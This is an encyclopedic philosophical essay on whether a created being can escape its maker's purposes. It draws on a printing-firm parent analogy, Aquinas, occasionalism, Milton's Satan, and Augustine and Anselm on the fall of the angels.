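# Whether a created intelligence can escape its makers' purposes and goals

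## What would count as escaping a maker's purposes?

Theologians have long asked whether creatures, chiefly angels and human beings, can act against the purposes of the God who made them. Philosophers have asked whether a maker can produce a will other than its own. Since the nineteenth century, writers have asked both questions about machines, including machines that learn. A maker is anyone or anything that brings a being into existence, such as a god, a parent or a company. A creature is any being that has a maker, whether or not it is alive or conscious.

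An early case appears in the Babylonian Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic law and story (Sanhedrin 65b, in English in Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings*, 2025). The sage Rava claims that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He cites a verse of Isaiah about sins that separate people from God, and *The Jewish Link* (2025) takes him to mean that people without such sins would have the power to create. Rava then creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man and gets no answer. He concludes that one of the sages made him and orders him, "Return to your dust!" The Aramaic text calls him only *gavra*, "a man". In the English text of Sefaria's *The Golem*, the translator adds the word "golem", which later legend uses for an artificial servant of clay.

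Nothing in the story suggests that Rava's man wanted anything. The passage does not describe his silence as a refusal to speak, and he did not protest the order that ended him. A creature without a will cannot escape its maker's purposes. Even so, it is hard to say whether he served Rava's purpose, because the Talmud never gives Rava's reason for making him. If Rava wanted to show that a righteous man can create, the creature had succeeded by the time he reached Zeira, but if Rava wanted to give Zeira someone to talk to, the creature failed by not answering. The calf in the next lines clearly served its makers' purpose. Two other sages, Hanina and Oshaya, study a work called the Book of Creation every Sabbath eve, a calf comes into being for them, and they eat it.

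### What the maker wanted, and what the creature wants

Much confusion about creatures and makers comes from failing to distinguish four things. Suppose a woman owns a printing firm and has a daughter, partly because she wants someone to run the firm after her. Running the firm is the *maker's purpose*, what the maker made the being for. She cannot give a child that purpose directly, so she brings the girl up to take pride in the family name and expects this pride to keep her at the firm. Pride in the name is the *installed goal*, the goal the maker tried to give the being. But the daughter cares most about her mother's approval. That is her *actual goal*, the one that guides what she does. The *maker's interests* are whatever would be good for the mother, such as a secure old age, whether or not she thought of it when she planned a family.

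While the mother is alive, the daughter will behave in much the same way whether she wants her mother's approval or takes pride in the family name. In either case she works late, learns the accounts and turns down other jobs. An observer could not easily tell which goal she has, and the mother may never find out that the upbringing failed to instil the one she intended. The difference is likely to show after the mother dies, when the daughter can no longer win her approval.

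Even if the upbringing had worked perfectly, the firm might still have had nobody to run it. A daughter who was proud of the family name could honour it by going into politics. Her actual goal would then match the one her mother installed, but both would miss the mother's purpose, because the mother picked a poor stand-in for what she wanted. Conversely, the mother could get her heir even though her method failed, if the daughter ignored every speech about the family but spent her afternoons with the foreman and came to love the presses.

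The mother's interests can differ from both her purpose for her daughter and the goals she instilled in her. Suppose the printing trade is dying and only one buyer is left. The daughter could pay for her mother's retirement by forcing the sale, though this would defeat the purpose. Loyally keeping the firm open until the family savings were gone would fulfil the purpose but ruin her mother. The instilled goals can hurt the mother too. Pride in the name could make the daughter turn the buyer away, and a hunger for approval could lead her to hide the bad figures until it was too late to sell.

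### Four senses of escape

"Escape" has at least four senses, and they differ in how much the maker loses.

The weakest form of escape is *failure*, when a creature does not do what its maker made it for. This requires no will: a clock that loses ten minutes a day fails its maker, and the fault is usually the maker's. But we have to know a thing's purpose to call it a failure. We can't say whether Rava's man failed, because we don't know what Rava made him for.

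*Disobedience* is stronger. The creature understands its maker's command and does not carry it out. A clock cannot disobey, because it cannot understand a command. But disobedience can still serve the maker's purpose. If the mother, tired and badly advised, tells her daughter to sign a contract that would ruin the firm, the daughter may refuse in order to do what she was born to do.

In *divergence*, the creature acts from a goal the maker did not intend, though its conduct may reveal little of this. The daughter who works for approval has diverged from the first day, without breaking a rule or missing a target. Divergence can also be harmless or even lucky, as with the girl who loved the presses. It counts as more than disobedience because a maker can respond to disobedience by correcting or repeating the order, while a creature that has diverged may follow orders for its own reasons, and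 only as long as those reasons last.

The strongest sense is *defeat*, in which the creature brings about something that the maker cannot turn to its own ends. Whether this has happened depends on the maker as much as on the creature. If the daughter sells to a rival who scraps the machines, her mother can still turn the sale to her own ends by taking the money and starting again, unless she is bankrupt or dead.

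The higher kinds of escape in this order do not always include the lower ones. A devoted heir who burns down her mother's factory by dropping a cigarette has defeated her mother's purpose without disobeying her or pursuing a different goal.

Later answers to the question differ partly because they take it in different senses. A theologian can hold without contradiction that an angel disobeyed God and that nothing has ever escaped God's plan, because disobeying a maker is different from defeating the maker's plan. Someone who has watched a device break down has seen it fail, but would need much more evidence to say that it had aims of its own. Each sense also requires different evidence. A record of orders and responses can show whether a creature disobeyed. Establishing divergence requires knowing what guides the creature, which good behaviour may conceal. Defeat can be the hardest to establish,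 since a maker with enough time and power may yet find a use for what happened.

### Two kinds of maker

How far a creature can depart from its maker's purposes also depends on what the maker supplied. *Creation and Conservation Once More* discusses the doctrine of the Fourth Lateran Council of 1215 that God created all things "out of nothing". On this view, God had no earlier material to work on, so none could resist. The main monotheisms add that God keeps creatures in existence after their beginning, a doctrine called conservation. Deists accept creation without conservation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creation and Conservation*, they believe that God brought the world into being but that it has needed no divine involvement since.

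Plato described a different kind of maker in the *Timaeus*, his dialogue on the formation of the universe. His Craftsman finds a disorderly mass already there and imposes mathematical order on it, copying an eternal model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Timaeus* (2005), the materials have properties of their own, which Plato groups under Necessity, and the Craftsman can neither change nor remove them. He can only choose materials whose properties suit his purposes, which Plato calls persuading Necessity. Persuasion cannot always secure everything he wants. A massive covering would protect the brain but dull sensation, so no design gives both protection and sensation in full. The finished world is only as excellent as its nature allows. Many ancient Platonists read the story as a metaphor for principles that always hold, but on that reading too the material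 sets the limit.

The Craftsman in the *Timaeus* makes individual souls himself but leaves human bodies to lesser gods, whom he also made. A human being therefore has several makers, and "the maker's purpose" could mean more than one thing if they ever disagreed.

Human makers are in the Craftsman's position, with further handicaps. The mother in the example did not design her daughter's temperament or the market for printing. She can also be away when it matters, or wrong about what pride in a name will do, and she will probably die first. Plato's Craftsman is supremely good and has none of these troubles. All four kinds of escape are plainly possible against a maker like the mother. Against a maker who supplied and sustains everything, defeat looks impossible on its face, and even failure is puzzling, since there was no stubborn material to cause the defect. The two makers' interests differ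 too. A mother can be worse off because of what her child does, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) notes that a perfect God's motive for creating cannot have been any sort of utility, so it seems that such a maker could not lose anything of that sort either.

David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) bears on whether an argument about one kind of maker applies to the other. Its three speakers disagree about how far God resembles a human maker. Cleanthes sees the world as one great machine made up of smaller machines, and infers that its author resembles a human mind with much larger faculties. Philo replies that a house is good evidence of a builder because we have experience of builders and houses, but nobody has watched a universe being built. He adds that an inference grows weaker with every difference between the cases. The circulation of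 blood in frogs and fishes gives a strong presumption that it circulates in humans, but those who reasoned from animals to the sap in plants turned out to be mistaken. Demea, the most pious of the three, objects to the whole comparison because human thought is shifting and pieced together, and God's cannot be. Cleanthes answers that a mind without distinct and successive acts is not a mind.

Their dispute about God's nature also affects what "purpose" means. The mother's purpose is a thought she had at some time in her life and could later have dropped. Philo sees no reason to suppose that God planned the world as an architect plans a house. If he is right, acting against God's purpose cannot simply mean spoiling a plan of that sort, and anyone who uses the phrase needs to explain what it means. His caution about analogies applies both to reasoning from God to human makers and to reasoning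 from human makers to God. A proof that nothing can thwart God would not show that heirs cannot thwart a founder, and a daughter outwitting her mother is poor evidence about whether angels can thwart God.

### Two accounts of freedom

If a created intelligence disobeys its makers or diverges from their purposes, we can still ask whether it acted freely. Philosophers disagree about what acting freely requires, and especially about whether it is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the remote past and the laws of nature together allow only one course of events, including human choices.

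*Compatibilism* is the view that free will is compatible with determinism. In an early version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), Thomas Hobbes held that a person is free if he finds "no stop, in doing what he has the will, desire, or inclination to doe". Later compatibilists in this tradition added that a person could have done otherwise if, had she wanted to, she would have. A counterexample seriously damaged this analysis. Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a choice of two puppies, one blond and one black, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have taken the blond one had she wanted it, so the analysis implies that she was able to, but she wasn't, because she couldn't want it. A maker who could make a created intelligence incapable of wanting something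 in this way would not need locks or orders to prevent it from acting. Many present-day compatibilists therefore require more than the absence of obstacles. Some say the process behind a choice must respond to reasons, and others say the person must act from motives she identifies with.

*Libertarian freedom*, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, requires that nothing beyond a person's control determined her choice. Its defenders want the person to be the ultimate source of what she does, so that something necessary for the act begins with her. If the mother's training and the daughter's genes together made it inevitable that the daughter would stay at the firm, a libertarian will say that she did not stay freely, even if she stayed gladly. A compatibilist will ask whether a good enough reason to leave could have moved her.

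The libertarian demand is especially awkward for anything with a maker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free will presents the argument that a creature's choices, if determined, trace back to whatever gave rise to the creature, so they can begin with the creature only if its character and circumstances leave them open. On a view that goes back to the medieval theologian Anselm, God is different because his nature owes its existence to nothing, so he would be the source of his own will even if he could not have willed otherwise.

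Neither account treats freedom and escape as the same thing. The slow clock doesn't do what its maker intended, yet it has no freedom. Suppose a daughter weighs every other offer, could take any of them, and stays at the firm because she loves the work. She may be free by both accounts even though she is doing exactly what her mother had her to do.

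## Can a creature resist the maker that keeps it in existence?

The best-developed case that no creature can escape God starts from conservation, the idea that God keeps creatures in existence. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, made this case in his *Summa Theologiae*. In New Advent's *Question 104. The special effects of the divine government*, he separates two ways of keeping something in existence. One is to remove a danger, as a man does when he stops a child from falling into a fire. The child needs him only when there is a danger. The other is to sustain the thing's existence directly, and Aquinas thinks creatures need God in this way. Without God's action they would not last a moment, even if nothing threatened them.

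Aquinas explains this with the example of a builder. The builder causes what Aquinas calls the "becoming" of a house. Once built, the house stands without him because cement, stone and wood hold together, a property he did not give them. Parents are in the same position. Aquinas argues that a father cannot cause human nature as such, because he has that nature himself and would have to cause his own. He can only cause particular matter to become human.

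Aquinas compares the way creatures depend on God to the way air depends on the sun for light. Water stays hot for a while after the fire goes out because, he thought, it can take on heat in the way that fire has it. Air never takes on light in the way that the sun has it, so it goes dark as soon as the sun stops shining on it. Similarly, God exists by his own nature, while everything else has *derivative being*, existence received from something else. Aquinas adds that even God could not make a creature able to last without him, just as he could not make one that had not received its existence from him.

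The physics is out of date, but it only illustrates the claim about existence, which needs its own defence. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes argues that our existing now does not imply that we will exist a moment from now, unless some cause keeps reproducing us. Jonathan Kvanvig and Hugh McCann argue similarly that a creature could not have a power to keep itself in existence, because that power would have to produce its effect after its exercise was over. An opponent can answer that continuing to exist needs no power, and that only ceasing to exist needs a cause. Much of the case against escape depends on whether that answer is right.

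If a creature depends on God for its existence at every moment, as Aquinas holds, resistance looks hopeless. A prisoner can struggle against a jailer because the prisoner's strength doesn't come from the jailer, whereas all of the creature's strength comes from God. God could destroy the creature just by ceasing to sustain it. Aquinas believes God never does this, because God shows his power and goodness by keeping things in existence.

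### Creatures as real causes

A creature could depend on God for its existence and still do things by itself. In CCEL's *Whether God works in every agent?*, a later article of the *Summa*, Aquinas rejects the view that God does everything, so that God heats the room and the fire does not. He argues that a maker who could not give his creatures real powers would be weaker, and that the powers we find in things would be pointless if things did nothing with them. Elsewhere he adds that if God alone acted, it should make no difference which thing God acted through, yet we observe that it does. Creatures are therefore *secondary causes*, which really cause effects by powers they have from God.

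But God is still at work in everything they do. Every act aims at something that is good or seems good, and for Aquinas whatever is good resembles God, so God is in that sense the goal of every act. God also gave the creature its powers, keeps them in being, and sets them to work as a workman puts an axe to wood. One objection in the article is that a single act cannot come from two agents. Aquinas replies that this is true of two agents of the same rank, but that a primary and a secondary agent can produce the same act, as the woodcutter and the axe both produce the whole cut.

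Theists have disagreed about how closely God is involved in what created things do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Occasionalism* illustrates the positions with a gas flame under a coffee pot. Conservationists, such as the medieval theologian Durandus, held that God keeps the flame in existence and the flame boils the water. Concurrentists held that God and the flame both boil it directly, which is close to Aquinas's view. Occasionalists held that God boils it and the flame does nothing. A rebel has the most independence under Durandus's view, since God would keep him and his powers in existence but the revolt would be his own work. Many later theologians disliked this view because it seemed to make creatures less dependent on God after creation.

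### Why nothing falls outside God's government

In New Advent's *Question 103. The government of things in general*, Aquinas argues that nothing can happen outside the order of God's government. An ordinary cause fails to produce its effect when something outside it interferes. Digestion, for example, normally turns food into nourishment, but coarse food can prevent this. The coarseness has its own cause, perhaps careless milling, and so does the carelessness. God, however, is the cause of everything that exists, so nothing is left outside him to interfere. Whatever escapes the order of one cause does so through another cause, which is also under God.

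The mother with the printing firm is an ordinary cause. She can lose her daughter to a rival's offer and a falling market because she made neither of them. A maker who had also made the rival, the market and the daughter's liking for money would not have to fear losing the daughter this way.

The argument so far concerns causes, and a cause need not have a plan. Aquinas argues separately that God has one. In *The Will Of God*, he reasons that things without minds can act towards an end only if a mind has set that end for them, as an archer chooses an arrow's target. He concludes that the first cause must act by intellect and will. A reader who doubts this step could still accept that everything comes from God but deny that everything serves one of his purposes.

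Aquinas thinks a creature cannot resist God's government, partly because nobody acts for the sake of evil. Even a thief seeks some good, since money is good in itself, and God's government is directed to the good as a whole. Every inclination a creature has, including a free one, also comes from God, as an arrow's flight comes from the archer. But unlike the archer, who forces on the arrow a motion that is not in its nature, God gives creatures their natures, so they go where he sends them as if of their own accord. A sinner does resist a particular good that belongs to his nature or state of life, which is why God can justly punish him, but a thing that escaped God's order entirely would cease to exist.

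According to a verse in the First Letter to Timothy, God wants to save everyone, but Aquinas believed that God damns some people. In CCEL's *Whether the will of God is always fulfilled?*, he gives three ways of reading the verse. One, taken from John of Damascus, distinguishes God's *antecedent will* from his *consequent will*. A just judge wants all men to live, considering them simply as men, but wants to hang a particular man once he considers that the man is a murderer. The general wish is antecedent, and the wish that allows for all the circumstances is consequent. Only the consequent will is always fulfilled, and Aquinas says that only it is willing in the full sense. He places the distinction in the things God wills and not in God, who does not first want one outcome and then settle for another. A sinner who departs from God's will by sinning still fulfills it when God justly punishes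 him.

On this account, creatures can fail to fulfil God's purpose and disobey him, but they cannot defeat him. Divergence is harder to classify, because God forbade the thief's goal but also gave him the general pull towards good that led him to it.

### If God does everything

Occasionalism denies escape more completely. Its best-known early argument comes from al-Ghazali, a Sunni theologian who died in 1111. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Ghazali*, his *Tahafut al-Falasifa* (*Incoherence of the Philosophers*) attacks twenty positions of the Arabic Aristotelians. One of their views was that fire by its nature must burn cotton it touches. Al-Ghazali thought this would leave God unable to prevent the burning, and so make miracles impossible. He writes in the *Incoherence* that God blackens the cotton and breaks it up, either directly or through angels. On his account,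 we see contact and burning together because God creates them side by side. Either could occur without the other without contradiction, and God could equally keep a man alive after a beheading.

Scholars disagree about whether al-Ghazali denied creatures all causal power. Michael Marmura thinks he did, but Frank Griffel thinks he left room for creatures to be causes in a weaker sense, in which a cause does not make its effect inevitable.

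Nicolas Malebranche, a seventeenth-century French priest, denied that creatures have any power of their own. He held that a true cause has a necessary connection with its effect, and that only an all-powerful will has such a connection. If God willed the opposite of whatever the demons willed, he wrote, they could do nothing they wanted, so they have no power of their own. The entry on occasionalism answers with the example of a father who can push a door shut while his five-year-old son pulls at it. This shows that the father can overrule the boy, but not that the boy contributes nothing when his father helps him open it.

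Occasionalists have a better argument from conservation. God cannot keep a ball in existence without keeping it somewhere. If he creates it afresh at every moment, he makes it roll by creating it in a series of places, and no other ball seems to have any part in moving it. Philip Quinn tried to accept continuous creation without this consequence. In his example, God makes the water exist and the match makes it hot. Andrew Pavelich objected that only God could account for the motion at the first moment of a world created in motion, and that if creation is continuous, every later moment is also a creation out of nothing. A defender of Quinn can reply that later moments, unlike the first, have moments before them, and that created causes may act from one moment to the next. Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century American theologian, could not have used that reply, because he believed that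 nothing can act at a time when it does not exist.

In *Medieval Aristotelianism and the Case against Secondary Causation in Nature*, Alfred Freddoso calls occasionalism "a remarkably devout theory" and says it won more support among early modern philosophers than it had among medieval scholastics. On this theory, a rebel cannot make any movement against God, because God would be the one causing the movement. This makes it difficult to say what the rebel does that counts as rebelling.

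Muslim theologians had argued about that problem long before Malebranche. The Mu'tazilites, a school that put great weight on God's justice, held that human beings create their own acts through a power that God gives them. They reasoned that God forbids theft and would be unjust to punish a man for a theft that God himself had created. The Ash'arites, named after the former Mu'tazilite al-Ash'ari (d. 935), answered that there is only one creator. They cited a verse of the Qur'an (37:96) in which Abraham tells idol-worshippers that God created them and what they do. The Mu'tazilites read the last phrase as "what you make," meaning the idols. Al-Ash'ari also argued that if things happened in God's realm against his will, God would have to be inattentive or weak.

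Al-Ash'ari taught that God creates each human act and the person *acquires* it (*kasb*), a doctrine meant to keep people answerable for what they do. A man shaking with fever and a man walking across a room both move because God creates the movement. In the walker, God also creates a power that accompanies the movement, and this makes the walk his own. Critics asked what the power was for, since it did not cause the movement, and al-Ash'ari's acquisition became proverbial for an idea too subtle to grasp. The introduction to the English version of *Tahafut Al-Tahafut (The Incoherence of the Incoherence)*, Averroes's reply to al-Ghazali, gives an Ash'arite definition of the human will as the instrument of unalterable fate. Such a will can break God's commands, but only if God has already decided to create that act.

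The two schools also differed sharply over whether humans can judge God's fairness. Al-Ghazali tells a story against the Mu'tazilites about a child in heaven who asks why a grown man has a higher place. God answers that the man did many good works. He adds that he let the child die young because he knew the child would have become a sinner. Then the damned cry out from hell to ask why God did not let them die young too.

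### Satan's claim to have made himself

John Milton's Satan rejects the argument's premise by denying that he has a maker. In book V of *Paradise Lost* (1667), the loyal angel Abdiel reminds him that God made the angels. Satan asks who saw it happen. He remembers no time when he was not as he is now, so he declares that he and his fellows were "self-begot, self-raised", born by their own power when fate had run its course. He concludes that their strength is their own and that they will use it to find out who their equal is.

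Satan's argument in *Paradise Lost* that he made himself because he cannot remember being made is a poor one, since nobody remembers their own birth either. C. S. Lewis, the critic and Christian apologist, argued in *A Preface to Paradise Lost* (1942) that a being's ignorance of its own beginning shows that the beginning lay outside it. Satan's appeal to fate further weakens his case, because whatever fate produced did not produce itself. He seems to know this, since in book IV, alone after the revolt, he admits that God created him.

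Lewis's main answer is that a creature in revolt against its creator is fighting the source of its own powers, "including even his power to revolt". He compares it to the scent of a flower trying to destroy the flower. This reply depends on conservation as well as creation, meaning that the maker must keep the creature and its powers in existence after creating them. A pupil can kill his fencing master with a stroke the master taught him, because the pupil keeps the skill after the lessons stop. Scent, however, does not outlast the flower for long, and on Aquinas's view a rebel angel would not outlast God's support at all.

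If God keeps Satan in existence, God also sustains his revolt, and Milton accepts this. In book I of *Paradise Lost*, Satan can rise from the burning lake only because God permits it, and God permits it so that Satan's malice will end up bringing mercy to humankind.

### Whether "no escape" excludes anything

If God's will is fulfilled both when creatures obey and when they are punished for disobeying, then any course of events would seem to fulfil it. The claim that his will is always fulfilled could then never be wrong, but it would be as uninformative as a forecast that it will either rain or stay dry.

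Aquinas's claim would be false if evil had an independent source, as the Manichaeans believed, or if God had found his materials ready-made, as Plato's Craftsman did. The claim therefore rules out some views about what exists, but it cannot be used to predict how creatures will act, because a city of saints and a city of murderers would both fall under the universal cause.

Aquinas also thinks some ways of fulfilling God's will are better than others. In *De veritate*, a set of disputed questions, he writes that sinners "do not do God's will", although God's will is fulfilled in them. God made them for happiness, and they miss it. Since something God antecedently wanted does not happen, "God's will" doesn't just mean whatever occurs.

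This keeps the claim from being trivial but weakens it. The consequent will takes account of all the circumstances, including the sin. The judge who hangs a murderer gets what he wants given the murder, but he would have preferred that there had been no murder. The mother who starts again with the money from her daughter's sale is in a similar position. If their cases are a fair guide, "no escape" means that God always decides the final outcome, but doesn't always get what he would have liked best.

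Aquinas would reject the picture of a disappointed judge, because sin neither surprises God nor forces him to act. In *The Will Of God* he writes that God neither wills evil to happen nor wills it not to happen, but wills to permit it. The good that God draws from an evil need not benefit the person who did it, as when the cruelty of tyrants brings out the patience of martyrs. A sinner who never reaches the happiness God made him for has certainly missed his maker's purpose, but this is an odd sort of escape, because he is the one who loses by it.

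### Is God the author of sin?

The more closely God is involved in what creatures do, the more responsible he seems for their sins. In New Advent's *Question 79. The external causes of sin*, Aquinas considers the objection that God causes sin because he causes the free will, the free will causes sin, and whatever causes a cause also causes its effect. He replies by distinguishing a sinful act from its defect. When a man with a crooked leg limps, his power of movement causes the motion, and the crookedness causes the limp. Likewise, God causes everything real in a sinful act, while the created will causes the defect.

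The analogy of the crooked leg raises the question of who caused the defect. Injury or poor food can make a human leg grow crooked, but God faced no such outside interference. *The Problem with Aquinas's Original Discovery* follows the philosopher W. Matthews Grant in taking "defect" to mean a pure negation, an absence that is not yet a fault. A stone's inability to see, for example, is not a fault in the stone. If the defect is only an absence, then God did not have to make it. The hardest test for this account is the first sin of an angel whom God had made good.

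Leibniz mocked this kind of defence in an early paper on the author of sin. He compared it to saying that a painter who copies a large picture on a small canvas is the author of everything in the copy except its smallness. The objection is serious because, if God supplies every positive feature of an act, the act's failure to match his law seems to follow from those features. To answer it, a follower of Aquinas has to show that the will could have attended to God's law at that moment but did not, and that nothing God did determined whether it would.

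Aquinas says that nothing outside the will makes it sin. Robert Koons, in his notes on *Summa Theologiae, I, Q49, a1 and a2; I-II, Q9, a6*, takes him to mean that God moves the will without making the bad choice necessary. Aquinas also holds that God's will is effective enough to settle both whether and how things happen, so God can will some things to happen contingently, through causes that can fail. Critics doubt that a choice can remain open under a will that never fails, and the same doubt arises about later accounts of free creatures and God's control.

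Aquinas compares God to a ship's pilot. A pilot who is not steering causes a shipwreck only if he could have steered and had a duty to. God sometimes withholds help that would have prevented a sin, but Aquinas says God does so according to his wisdom and justice. This defence succeeds only if God does not owe the help, so someone who believes that makers owe help to what they make will still blame God.

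Aquinas's other comparison is with a servant who disobeys his master. We do not consider the master the cause of the disobedience, and Aquinas writes that we likewise should not trace sin back to God, because it "goes outside the order of the first cause". This is hard to reconcile with his claim in Question 103 that nothing goes outside that order. He probably means two different orders. Sin breaks the order of God's commands, which direct creatures to God as their goal. But the sinner still gets his existence and power to act from God, so he remains within the order of causes.

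An occasionalist cannot blame sin on the creature as one blames a limp on a crooked leg, because occasionalism gives the creature no causal part in the motion. The Ash'arites held that God creates the theft and is still not unjust, since nobody above him sets his obligations. This protects God's power completely, but it leaves human beings with no way to recognise his justice, which the Mu'tazilites had most wanted to defend.

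### Human makers as builders

The argument from a creature's continuing dependence on its maker does not apply to human makers. A human maker is like a builder, whose house stands after he leaves, and not like the sun, whose light disappears from the air when it sets. Aquinas observes in *Summa Contra Gentiles 3, chaps. 65-70* that art depends on nature for its materials, and that nature depends on God's creating. The stone and timber that keep the house standing without the builder may also warp or settle in ways he never wanted. Similarly, the mother's death would not take away her daughter's intelligence or skill with accounts, and the daughter could use both to close the firm.

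The argument from the universal cause also counts against human makers, because nothing guarantees that what escapes the mother's plan in one way will return to it in another. Both her antecedent wish that her daughter stay and her consequent wish for a good price if her daughter leaves can go unfulfilled.

The excuse of the crooked leg suits human makers better than it suits God because, like Plato's Craftsman, they work with materials whose faults they did not cause. The excuse of the pilot suits them less well, since a parent plainly has a duty to steer.

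Some human makers keep their products running. A mill stops soon after the miller shuts the sluice, much as the air goes dark without the sun. But the miller did not make the river, and anyone who gets control of the sluice can run the mill without him.

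## How could a creature made good turn against its maker?

According to Christian tradition, Satan began as a good angel with a sound mind and will, in surroundings that contained nothing bad, yet he rebelled. Aquinas's crooked leg does not explain this, because a leg made by a perfect maker should be straight. Wood (2015), in *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil*, presents this as a dilemma about Satan's motives. If his motives made his choice inevitable, God is responsible for it, since God gave Satan every motive he started with. If they did not, an angel with only good motives chose evil, and this looks like an accident that happened to him.

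The traditional answer is that Satan was proud and loved himself more than God. Wood objects that this pride itself needs explaining, because it is unclear how a creature whose mind worked properly could think himself more worthy of love than his perfect maker. If God had a good reason to permit the rebellion, that would justify God, but it would not explain why Satan chose to rebel.

When a daughter turns against her mother, we can usually explain it by her upbringing, the company she kept or the temper she inherited. The first sin has no such history, so it is an unusually clear test of whether a creature can turn against its maker by itself.

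### Augustine's two men

In *Augustine on the Origin of Moral Evil*, an extract from his fifth-century *The City of God*, Augustine insists that good and bad angels have the same nature and the same maker. They differ in what they will, since the good angels cling to God and the bad ones turned to themselves. He then asks what caused the first evil will and rules out several answers. He thinks it absurd that a good will could cause sin. If an earlier evil will was the cause, then that will was the first, and its own cause still has to be explained. An evil will cannot have existed from eternity either, because evil harms whatever it is in, so something good must have been there to harm.

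The remaining possibility is that something without a will made the angel's will evil. Augustine argues that such a thing must be inferior to an angel, because anything equal or superior would have a good will of its own. But even an inferior thing is good in its own way, and a good thing does not make a will evil. Avarice, he says, is a fault in the man who loves gold too much, not in the gold.

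Augustine supports this with the example of two men, exactly alike in body and mind, who see the same beautiful person. One gives way to an illicit desire, and the other restrains himself. The beauty cannot explain the difference, since both men saw it, and neither can their bodies or dispositions. An evil spirit's whispering cannot explain it either, because Augustine supposes that the spirit tempts both men equally, and the one who gives way must still consent. We can say only that one was willing and the other was not.

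Augustine concludes that an evil will has no *efficient cause*, meaning one that produces it as a potter produces a pot. It has only a *deficient cause*, because becoming evil is a falling short, which nothing produces in that way. He compares looking for the efficient cause to trying to see darkness or hear silence. His only further explanation is that God made creatures out of nothing, and that natures that come from nothing can fail, although God's own nature never can.

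This explains how an angel could fall, but not why Satan did. Gabriel came from nothing too, and he stood firm.

Augustine also had an answer that explains why only some angels fell. As Wood reads him, creatures tend to slip back towards nothingness unless God gives them further grace, and God gave the gift of perseverance to some angels but not to Satan and his followers. Satan acted on his own desires and nothing outside him forced him, so he was free by a compatibilist standard. But he fell and other angels did not because of a difference in what God gave them. God is like Aquinas's pilot, who could have steered the ship and did not, and Wood agrees with the critics who think this makes God responsible for the fall.

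Scott MacDonald, a modern philosopher, has tried to keep the idea of a deficient cause without appealing to missing grace. He argues that the fallen angels knew God was the highest good but failed to attend to it when they chose. His example is a man who goes for coffee with a colleague because he forgets that he promised to take his children to the park. MacDonald thinks this failure to attend needs no cause because it is not an action, but that the man is still to blame because he could have attended. Wood finds this believable about coffee but not about an angel's knowledge of God. He compares it to explaining an attempted theft of the *Mona Lisa* by saying that a regular visitor to the Louvre wanted the painting and happened not to think about the guards.

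### An angel built in stages

Anselm took up this question in *On the Fall of the Devil*, a dialogue he wrote in the eleventh century. He was then teaching monks at the Norman monastery of Bec, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm of Canterbury*. The dialogue begins with St Paul's question to the Corinthians, "What do you have that you did not receive?" A creature has only what God gives it, and everything God gives is good, so the student in the dialogue asks where the devil's sin came from.

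In chapters 12 to 14 the teacher asks the student to imagine God making an angel bit by bit. At first the angel can will but does not will anything. It cannot start willing by itself, because it would already have to will something in order to start. God must therefore give it something to want.

Suppose God gives an angel only the will for happiness. In Anselm's dialogue *On the Fall of the Devil*, the student wonders whether such an angel could will anything else, such as the means to happiness. The teacher replies that someone who wills one thing for the sake of another "really wills nothing other than his happiness". The blog essay *Anselm's 'On the Fall of the Devil' and the Will for Happiness* (2013) objects that he also wills the means, and that he may be wrong about what will make him happy. A man who swallows a useless pill for his health still wills to swallow it. Both points are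 fair, but Anselm can accept them, because the angel would still have happiness as its only final goal and no motive for holding back from it. It would want to be as happy as it could imagine, even to be like God, and if it could not have the higher pleasures, it would take the pleasures of animals. Anselm thinks we could not call its will unjust, because it could not will otherwise.

Next, suppose God gives the angel only the will for justice, by which Anselm means willing as one ought. The angel would always will what was right, but it would deserve no praise, because it still could not will anything else. It becomes responsible for what it wills only when God gives it both this will and the will for happiness. Anselm holds that the angel can then, by itself, either limit its wish for happiness to what is just or pursue more happiness than justice allows.

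In Anselm's account, the angel could turn against God without having been made with anything bad in him. The daughter in the printing firm diverged from her mother's plan because her upbringing gave her a goal her mother had not intended. Anselm's devil acted on a goal that God did intend. He wanted happiness, as God meant him to, but pursued it beyond the limit that his other God-given want would have set.

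Anselm doesn't specify what the devil wanted, only that it was some extra good that God was holding back. It was a real good, because God later gave it to the angels who stayed loyal. Anselm also changes Augustine's account of grace by saying that God offered perseverance to all the angels and the devil did not accept it. If John offers Tom a horse and Tom refuses, John has not given Tom a horse, but this is Tom's doing. In the same way, the devil lacked perseverance because God did not give it, and God did not give it because the devil did not accept it. The devil did want perseverance, but he wanted the extra good more. Anselm compares him to a miser who wants to keep his money but spends it because he wants food more.

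At the end, the student asks why the devil wanted the extra good more. The teacher answers that he willed it simply because he willed it. Nothing pushed or drew his will, which "was its own efficient cause" and its own effect.

Later theologians usually speak of two *affections* of the will, one for advantage and one for justice. Barnwell notes in *Why Can't the Devil Get a Second Chance?* that the dialogue uses the word "wills" and that Anselm began using "affections" in a later work. John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan theologian who died in 1308, took up both this distinction and the thought experiment. He says that an angel with only the affection for advantage would follow its intellect as an animal's appetite follows its senses. The affection for justice lets the will restrain its desire for advantage, and Scotus identifies this affection with the will's inborn freedom.

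This changes what the devil loses. Anselm thinks the devil gave up justice when he fell and could not get it back. Scotus thinks the devil still has the affection for justice in hell, because he could not lose it without losing his freedom. In Scotus's fuller account of the sin, the devil first loved himself too much and then wanted happiness for himself in the wrong way, for example sooner than God intended or without earning it. Like Anselm, though, Scotus thinks nothing beyond the will itself explains why one angel used its freedom to hold back and another did not.

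### Is a choice without a cause just luck?

If Anselm is right, two angels could be exactly alike until the moment of choice, with the same two wills and the same knowledge. One falls and the other does not, and nothing about either explains the difference. Critics say this makes the fall a matter of luck.

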